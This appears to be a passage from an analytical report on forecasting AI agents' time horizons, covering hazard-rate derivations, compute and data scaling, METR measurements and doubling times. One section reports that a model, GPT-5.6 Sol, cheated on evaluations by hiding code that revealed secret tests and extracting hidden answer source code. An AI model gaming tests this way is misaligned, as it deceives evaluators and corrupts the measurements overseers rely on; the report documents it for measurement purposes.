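Taken literally, the formula also gives horizons that are far too short. The Chinchilla law implies a reducible loss of about 0.25 per token for the 70-billion-parameter model it is named after. At that error rate, the model would have only about a 50% chance of getting three tokens in a row right. Models of that size write much longer correct passages, so most of the loss must come from harmless differences, such as a synonym in place of the word the author chose, and only a small share from mistakes that would ruin a task. Errors fall at the same rate as the loss if that share stays constant as models improve, and faster if it shrinks.

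*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares compute with horizons directly. It uses two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The horizons for the Llama models came from METR's own tasks, though from less careful runs than METR's usual ones, and the other horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. After adjusting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size, the paper finds that the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.454.

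That is almost exactly the exponent that seven-month doubling requires. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the exponent gives a doubling time of 206 days, or 228 days with Fogelson and colleagues' growth rates. The exponent comes from comparing small and large models with similar training, not from the trend over time, so the match isn't circular. But the estimate uses only 30 data points from two model families, and the relation levels off somewhat at the top of the range. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the match decisive either.

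If the exponent is 0.45 for horizons and 0.15 for loss, halving the loss would multiply the horizon by about eight. Training methods barely change within a model family, so new methods can't explain the difference between the exponents. The difference suggests that fatal errors fall much faster than the loss, roughly in proportion to its cube.

An agent's ability to repair its mistakes could produce such a relation. Suppose a mistake is fatal only if the agent makes it, fails to notice it and then fails to fix it. If each of those probabilities halves when the loss halves, the fatal error rate falls eightfold. The voting scheme that solved the Towers of Hanoi similarly cubes the error rate, because a wrong move requires three wrong votes. At the growth rates above, the time horizon would double every 20 months with one such probability, every 10 months with two and in just under seven months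 with three. Nobody has tested whether the mistakes of real agents have this structure, and the calculation would fail if an agent tends to miss the mistakes it tends to make.

Reinforcement learning could also contribute to the fall in error rates, at least in recent years. The Chinchilla law describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, which penalizes mistakes that make a task fail but not the choice of one synonym over another. Epoch AI reports that its index of model capabilities has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

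A one-time gain can't sustain the trend, however. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made the chain that DeepSeek's model could complete more than 25 times as long. That is 4.6 doublings, or a little under three years of growth at the seven-month rate. Reinforcement learning would keep errors falling faster than the loss only if developers kept scaling it up and its returns held. It also can't explain why horizons were already growing quickly before reasoning models existed. The gains from longer reasoning also depend on how much compute an agent uses per task, which is a separate question.

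*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the returns will hold. It trained two small models on increasingly difficult problems and measured how many steps ahead they could reason without writing anything out. The number of steps grew as compute to the power of 0.39 for one model and 0.23 for the other, both larger than the Chinchilla exponent. But a curve that levels off fit the data better than the power law, whose error was 2.7 and 5.6 times as large.

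A hazard that declines during a task would also narrow the gap. With a shape parameter of 0.6 within tasks, a hazard that halves every 20 months would double horizons every 12 months. But METR's repeated runs don't support such a decline. If the hazard instead rises during a task, with a shape parameter of 2, horizons would double every 40 months.

### Errors as gaps in what a model has learned

In an account from 2026, mistakes come from gaps in knowledge rather than the random slips assumed in the compute argument. Any field of work contains a large pool of subtasks, and a longer task draws more of them. An agent fails a task if it includes a subtask the agent has not learned to do. The error rate is the share of the pool that the agent has not learned. If that share is 2%, a task of 34 subtasks has an even chance of including only subtasks the agent has learned.

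This gives the same horizon formula without any randomness in the agent's behavior. It could also explain success curves that fall more slowly than an exponential. A ten-hour task often repeats the same kinds of work, so it may contain fewer than ten times as many *distinct* subtasks as a one-hour task.

The missing share would shrink as training covers more of the pool. An agent will rarely get a subtask badly wrong if it has seen many similar ones, but it may well fail if it has seen a vaguely similar one only once or twice. Developers have used exponentially growing amounts of data, so if the missing share falls as a power law in the amount of relevant data, it falls exponentially over time.

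A law linking time horizons to data would resemble Wright's law, which holds that the cost of making a product falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in its popular form, is that the cost of computer chips falls steadily over time. Wright's law explains that pattern, because chip production grew exponentially, and it also predicts what happens when production slows. Similarly, a law based on data would predict a bend in the horizon trend when the supply of data changes, which a trend fitted to release dates can't do.

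Relevant data is harder to count than the units a factory has made. A text about cooking probably does little for an agent's programming, and a thousand practice runs on one kind of bug may cover less of the pool than ten runs on different bugs. Developers have also shifted their mix of data from internet text toward practice on chosen tasks. Without an independent measure of relevance, one could explain almost any change in horizons by a change in relevant data. The account's proponent offers it only as a best guess, is unsure why the missing share should follow a power law, and concedes that the account doesn't straightforwardly explain why the same model does better when it reasons for longer.

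METR's repeated runs partly test whether failures come from fixed gaps in knowledge or from random slips at a constant rate. If every failure came from a fixed gap, an agent would be as likely to succeed twice on a task as once. With random slips, succeeding twice would be as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. The ratio of the single-success task's length to the double-success task's length would therefore be 1 for fixed gaps and 2 for slips. GPT-5's ratio in the older data is 1.23, which is closer to fixed gaps, but the median model's ratio on timed tasks in the newer data is about 1.7, which is closer to slips. Critics of the account similarly argue that some tasks are consistently hard, but that agents often pass even those some of the time.

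Another objection is that models could get better at generalizing, or handling cases unlike those in their training data. People manage years-long projects after seeing far less data than any language model. If better algorithms let models learn more from each example, the missing share could shrink without more data. The proponent accepts that this could change the exponent but maintains that a model still needs somewhat relevant examples to generalize from.

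If this account is right, horizon growth will slow soon. Developers may have been increasing the compute used for practice on checkable tasks about tenfold a year, which they can't keep up for long. Growth in that compute would first fall to about fourfold a year, in line with total compute, and later to about 1.5-fold, the rate at which hardware improves. Under a power law, the horizon's doubling time would become 1.7 times as long at the fourfold rate and 5.7 times as long at the 1.5-fold rate. Gains in software and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, would also transfer poorly to fields such as medicine or robotics until developers collect data there.

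### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar forecast from compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute through some fixed function. With *g* for the exponential growth rate of each quantity and *γ* for the exponent that links compute to horizons, this gives

g(horizon) = γ × (g(training compute) + g(algorithms))

They then assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that compute limits those experiments. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms improve at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing exponentially. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithms is a constant multiple of the growth rate of that compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, both terms on the right are proportional to the growth rate of that total, so the growth rate of the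 horizon is too.

Under this model, if growth in research compute slows from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its exponential rate halves, so the doubling time for time horizons goes from seven months to 14.

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose spending on compute stopped growing, so that compute grew only through better hardware, at the 1.36-fold a year that Fogelson and colleagues use. If algorithms continued to improve 2.8-fold a year regardless, as in their model, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about 13. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, the doubling time would rise to about 32 months.

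There is evidence that algorithmic progress and compute growth are linked. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research finding that many algorithmic improvements, including the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, help more at larger scales. Some of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore come from old ones helping more as compute increases, and this benefit would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

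The assumption that researchers' work doesn't limit progress is less secure. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more compute. Whether that is possible depends on how well research labor can replace compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study by Whitfill and Wu, who found that labor could replace compute easily when they counted all research compute, but hardly at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. If labor can replace compute easily, and AI systems can supply the labor, horizons could keep growing quickly through a compute slowdown.

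Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast only on OpenAI, which had the most data available on both horizons and compute. They reconstructed its research compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending, but had to guess which chips it used, their price and how intensively it used them. They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

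With the slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth remains when the slowdown begins. If the returns to compute are already diminishing, as the flattening in the data may indicate, even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two. These dates depend on one company's plans and on an exponent that would have to hold far beyond the models used to estimate it, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

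### Whether the slowdown has begun

Growth in OpenAI's total compute had not slowed by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this compute was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that this spending would nearly quadruple OpenAI's compute again in 2026.

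OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company told investors in February 2026 that it was targeting around $600 billion by 2030, but the figure in a July presentation was about $856 billion. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, since the later figure includes infrastructure. The forecast depends on how fast spending grows each year, which can't be determined from a larger total alone.

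Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total.

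Supply growth could speed up again. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But that is only one supplier's growth over one quarter. Sustaining fourfold growth for the leading developers would eventually require worldwide spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

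Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, and estimates that runs longer than that would not make economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a similar slowdown in all research compute would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to nearly nine months.

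Research compute is a better input for that model than total compute, which includes the compute that serves customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and research had a larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. Because chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, research compute would grow about 2.7-fold. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute had historically grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon, which grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months. The difference is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, but growth in research compute can slow even when growth in total compute doesn't.

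Outsiders can't check training compute very well, because information on closed models has been scarce since early 2025. The best reading of the 2026 data is that growth in chip supply has slowed but hasn't yet affected the leading developers. That is consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' forecast that compute wouldn't fall well below its trend until about 2028.

### Why generations keep poor time

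In both accounts, errors fall as training inputs grow, and those inputs don't grow by equal amounts between releases. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the error rate is proportional to compute to the power of −0.45, a model released four months after its predecessor makes about a third fewer errors, and one released a year after makes about 70% fewer. At that rate, errors halve with each generation only if generations are a little under seven months apart.

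Training compute grew roughly 100-fold from each of OpenAI's early numbered models to the next. At the same exponent, that growth alone would cut errors by a factor of about eight each time. The pattern did not hold for GPT-5, which used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more.

Training compute can also grow by very different amounts within a single generation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 × 10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and labels the last two figures speculative. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together, but Sonnet 4 used 1.5 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Opus 4 used 4.4 times as much. With Whitfill and colleagues' exponent, those increases alone would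 lengthen the horizon by about 20% and 96%, respectively.

Training one release with more compute doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

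## How the prediction compares with measured horizons

If an agent's hazard rate is constant during a task, halving that rate doubles its time horizon. Every published doubling time is therefore also an estimate of how long agents' hazard rates took to halve.

### Doubling times and the hazards they imply

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend on its larger task suite and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before the November 2026 update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time in the update at 3.6 months.

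With a doubling time of *D* days, a constant hazard falls by a factor of 2^(365/D) each year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly fall in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2019, January 2026 suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's chart before November 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |
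| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Suppose an agent fails on average once per 100 minutes of human work. A year later, its successor would fail about once every six hours of human work at the 207-day rate, or about once every 28 hours at the 89-day rate.

Under the same assumption, a model's hazard rate is ln 2 / T50, or 0.693 divided by its 50% horizon in minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Hazard per human minute |
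|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 0.10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

The first four horizons and the doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predate March 3, 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fit that discourages extreme values. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes and raise its hazard to 0.27% per minute. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, the 89-day doubling time would lengthen by only about four days.

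Changing the tasks matters more. On the original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, which gives a hazard of 0.51% per minute. On the January 2026 suite, the same model has a horizon of 214 minutes and a hazard of 0.32% per minute. The choice of suite also affects the apparent progress between models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite, but 1.5 times on the newer one.

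### Why these hazards can't confirm the explanation

The hazards in the table fall at the rate the derivation requires because each one is calculated as 0.693 divided by a horizon. If the horizon doubles, the hazard must halve, whatever caused the improvement.

The calculation would appear to explain a trend that wasn't exponential equally well. If horizons had grown linearly by one hour a year, from one hour to two, three and four, the calculated hazards would be 1.16%, 0.58%, 0.39% and 0.29% per minute.

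Testing the prediction requires per-step error rates measured without using the horizons. Researchers could give several generations of models a set of long tasks with a check at every step. For each model, they would estimate the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step, given none so far, and use it to predict how much longer the model's horizon should be than its predecessor's. They would then compare these predictions with horizons measured on the same kind of task. Nobody has published such a comparison for the models in METR's trend.

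Data on two models allow a crude check of the prediction. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and xAI's Grok 4 could add 384. If each model's per-step error rate is constant, GPT-5's horizon should be 5.7 times as long as Grok 4's at every threshold. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's 50% horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so GPT-5's was only 1.25 times as long.

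This mismatch doesn't refute the derivation, because adding numbers is a very different kind of step from finding a bug, and a model can improve a lot at one without improving much at the other. But it means that error rates on a convenient artificial task are a poor substitute for error rates in software work.

### Whether all thresholds grow together

METR's data allow some tests that aren't circular. If the hazard is constant and every task of a given length is equally risky, horizons at all thresholds should grow at the same rate, and the 80% horizon should always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

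Over the long run, the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues give doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, compared with 212 and 213 in the first version. This agreement is some evidence against explanations in which agents learn to attempt longer tasks without becoming more reliable on shorter ones. It is weaker evidence for a constant hazard, since any success curve that stretches over longer tasks without changing shape would produce the same agreement.

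Individual models are less regular. The following 80% horizons come from METR's original suite, except for the last row.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
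| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 93 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 | at least 5 hours |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are from tdo. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam read it off METR's chart.

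Every ratio is below 0.32, so the simplest form of the derivation fails here, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain ratios this low.

The steady drop from 0.25 to 0.09 is harder to explain, because the ratio would have stayed constant if each new model had cut the risk of every task by the same factor. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold, doubling about every four months, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.8-fold, doubling about every eleven months.

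Newer models may have improved more on long tasks than on the short ones they occasionally fail. Barry's reanalysis for METR showed that an 80% horizon depends heavily on a few odd failures on easy tasks, so the drop may instead be mostly noise.

The measured horizons of Claude Mythos Preview support the second reading. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew 16-fold and the 50% horizon at least 16-fold, so most of the gap that had opened by November 2025 may have closed within months. However, METR changed its task suite in the meantime, and the 50% figure is only a lower bound.

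Epoch AI's index of model capabilities gives another estimate of how fast the 80% horizon grows. Naam cites a rule of thumb that this horizon doubles with every five extra points on the index. Epoch AI reports gains of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 80% horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the later figures for the 50% horizon. The rule comes from METR's own sample of models, so the estimate extends METR's 80% trend instead of testing it.

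On balance, horizons at different success thresholds grow at about the same rate over several doublings, but not reliably from one model to the next. A forecaster can reasonably assume that the 80% horizon will double about as fast as the 50% horizon over the next few years, but shouldn't assume that the next model's 80% horizon will be a third, or even a fifth, of its 50% horizon.

### Whether the rate is steady

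The derivation gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis only if the hazard keeps falling by the same factor every year. METR's data suggest that the factor changed around 2024.

The first signs of faster growth were in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Counting only models from 2024 onward shortened the doubling time on their tasks from 207 days to 143. They also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this figure is too short because the time estimates for those tasks are for people who already know the code, and may understate how long the easier tasks take a newcomer.

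The horizons in the table of hazards also show faster doubling. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 4.1 times in 23 months, or once every 5.6 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months. Comparing two models at a time is noisier than fitting a line to all of them.

Extrapolating the original trend from early 2025 would have given a poor forecast for 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At the original rate of one doubling every 207 days, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about six and a half hours. At 131 days per doubling, it would have been 19 hours, and at 89 days, 76 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Faisal cites a report in The Information that it can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of roughly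 40 hours, the original trend's forecast was too low by a factor of about six.

Some of the apparent change could come from using human time to measure task difficulty. Fithian points out that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it. The 17-fold fall in hazard between the two models therefore overstates the improvement.

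But this makes the speed-up since 2024 look larger. If horizons grew quickly between 2023 and early 2025 partly because increases were easy in that range, then models improved more slowly in that period than their horizons imply, while the growth since then came where each tenfold increase is hard to achieve. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in human task times changes doubling times by less than 10%, so it doesn't remove the speed-up either. His worry that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people is untested and could still matter.

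The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports evidence from outside the horizon data. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up as of October 2026 to AI systems that helped with the research.

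If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with such an index, the horizon's doubling time nearly halves when the index grows 1.9 times as fast. The hazard could then fall faster even if compute kept growing at the same rate, which training compute alone can't explain. The finding covers one company, and some of the models behind it are unreleased.

The assumption of a constant factor therefore holds at best within periods of a few years. The algebra still gives the doubling time for whatever factor applies, but the derivation can't be used to predict how long the present factor will last.

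### Where the measurements run out

The horizon estimates for the newest models are also the least certain. METR wrote in January 2026 that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. An agent's estimated horizon depends on the tasks it fails, so when it fails very few, chance largely determines the estimate.

Under the constant-hazard formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon fails an eight-hour task 13% of the time, while an agent with an 80-hour horizon fails it 7% of the time. If all 31 of the longest tasks in the January suite took exactly eight hours, the first agent would fail about four of them and the second about two, so doubling the horizon would change the result by only about two tasks. Repeating the same tasks helps only a little, because an agent tends to pass or fail the same ones every time.

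The confidence intervals are therefore very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.23% to 0.02% per minute. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The choice of curve also matters for horizons this long, as Barry's test on the same model showed.

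Cheating makes the measured horizon of one later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores such runs.

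That is a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings. The width of this range is one problem for the derivation. Another is that an agent that finds the answer key has skipped most of the steps in the task, so its success doesn't show how often it gets a step wrong. Counting the run as a failure doesn't show this either, because the agent may have been able to do the task honestly.

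Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks, which should make longer horizons measurable. But longer tasks are more expensive to time, so more of their lengths have to be estimated. A systematic error in those estimates would distort the trend at the longest horizons, where a slowdown or further speed-up would first appear.

### Horizons in other fields

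METR's tasks are mostly software, so the growth rate of horizons measured on them might be specific to software. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine other benchmarks, using measured human times where they existed and estimates elsewhere. For benchmarks with results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted the usual curve. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the average slope from METR's own tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

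In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. If the hazard is constant over the course of a task, these doubling times imply that it fell between 4-fold and 64-fold a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field.

Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. One proposed cause is inaccurate mouse clicks, which were involved in 75% of the failed examples on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This fits well with the picture of a task as a chain of steps. If every task needs many clicks and a model often misses, its horizon will be short however well it reasons. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole cause, however, because models also did poorly on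 WebArena, where they can read a web page as text.

Self-driving is unusual because one can observe the hazard directly, as the average time or distance between failures. METR estimated that Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, so the hazard fell only about 1.5-fold a year. An exponential fall in errors seems to be common, but it is at least ten times faster in the fastest field in the comparison than in the slowest, so the chain of steps does not determine its speed.

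Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If each minute of video carried the same risk of failure, success would fall from 81.7% at two minutes to below 5% at 30. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. If so, the derivation predicts the smaller drop, because length should reduce success only where it adds chances to fail. A benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily have a meaningful horizon just because its tasks vary in length.

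A test on WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, had data extending to 2026 but no human completion times. Its creator instead had four language models estimate how long each problem would take a typical AI researcher. Across ten successive leading models, the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

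When the creator estimated three of the tasks himself, his times were three to eight times shorter than the language models' guesses. Using his times to calibrate the other guesses lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. A single exponential fitted the whole period well, with no visible bend in 2024, but only a couple of the models were from before then. The result supports fast exponential growth outside METR's suite, although it depends on the language models' guesses being wrong by about the same factor for short and long tasks.

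### Success on real research work

Benchmark tasks tend to be ones that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

Data from inside AI companies show a much larger gap in horizon length. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend with capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about AI's present abilities and future growth.

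Part of this gap comes from using different people's working times to measure task length. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code changes, and a company's researchers are more like maintainers. If that ratio applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The rest could arise because real work is less well specified and harder to check, which would give agents fewer chances to notice and fix mistakes.

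OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also provides figures for testing growth. It estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for those taking two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those taking four to eight hours.

A single constant hazard doesn't fit these numbers. Under that assumption, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a 23% success rate on the shorter tasks implies 5% on the longer ones, but the measured rate was 13%. In October, 46% on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones, but the measured rate was 35%. Differences between kinds of work probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

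The growth is nevertheless fast. October's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than March's agents did on tasks half as long, so the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Estimating the 50% horizon requires fitting a curve. If each band's typical length is its geometric midpoint, METR's logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 133 in October, a doubling time of five months. A Weibull curve gives 35 and 131 minutes, a doubling time of under four months.

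Time horizons at middling success rates seem to be growing roughly as fast on real research tasks at OpenAI as on METR's benchmark, but from a much lower level. Naam finds far slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones, as they did in METR's results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

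OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, which could skew the comparison in a way that a fixed benchmark avoids. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide progress, or learn to pick tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate it.

Work that calls for judgment may have no measurable horizon. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If models fail at every task length, the success curve never crosses 50%. The number of steps also doesn't matter when a model can't yet do one of them.

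## Other explanations of the same growth

Another possible explanation of the horizon trend is that agents fail long tasks because long tasks tend to be hard. A model that can't do one step of a task will fail it however few steps there are. Others attribute the growth to training on tasks like METR's or to bigger budgets for each task, and some forecasters doubt that the growth is exponential.

### Difficulty instead of length

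Item response theory is a set of statistical methods developed for exams. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. For an agent with ability *a* and a task with difficulty *b*,

log-odds of success = k × (a − b)

where *k* sets how sharply success changes with the gap. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time human time *t* doubles, so b = log₂ t, and ability rises by one unit every *D* months, so a = a₀ + m/D after *m* months. The agent succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty:

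a = b

a₀ + m/D = log₂ T50

T50 = 2^(a₀) × 2^(m/D)

The 50% horizon doubles every *D* months. This derivation assumes only that ability rises steadily and that difficulty grows with the logarithm of task length. It doesn't divide tasks into steps or use an error rate.

METR's method already has this form. Kwa and colleagues adapted it from item response theory, but they set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results. An agent's ability is then the logarithm of its time horizon.

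The two accounts make many of the same predictions. In the ability account, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate, as they do in the chain-of-steps account. The accounts differ more on single tasks that an agent almost never completes. Halving the hazard raises a task's success rate to its square root, so a task at 1% goes to 10%. If a unit of ability doubles the odds instead, the same task goes to only 2%. For a task at 50%, the predictions are 71% and 67%. About eight runs per task, as in METR's original study, are far too few to tell 2% from 10% on one task.

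METR's data allow a test of how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans. Drew Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Overall, human time predicts difficulty well, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat.

That flat stretch is hard to explain with a chain of steps. If the hazard is constant, an agent with an eight-minute horizon should complete 84% of two-minute tasks and 7% of 30-minute tasks. But for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, success rates level off across this range. Either the longer tasks in this range don't contain many more chances to fail, or the time a human takes is a poor measure of how many they contain. The ability account explains the flat stretch easily, because a small gain in ability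 carries a model across it and makes its horizon jump.

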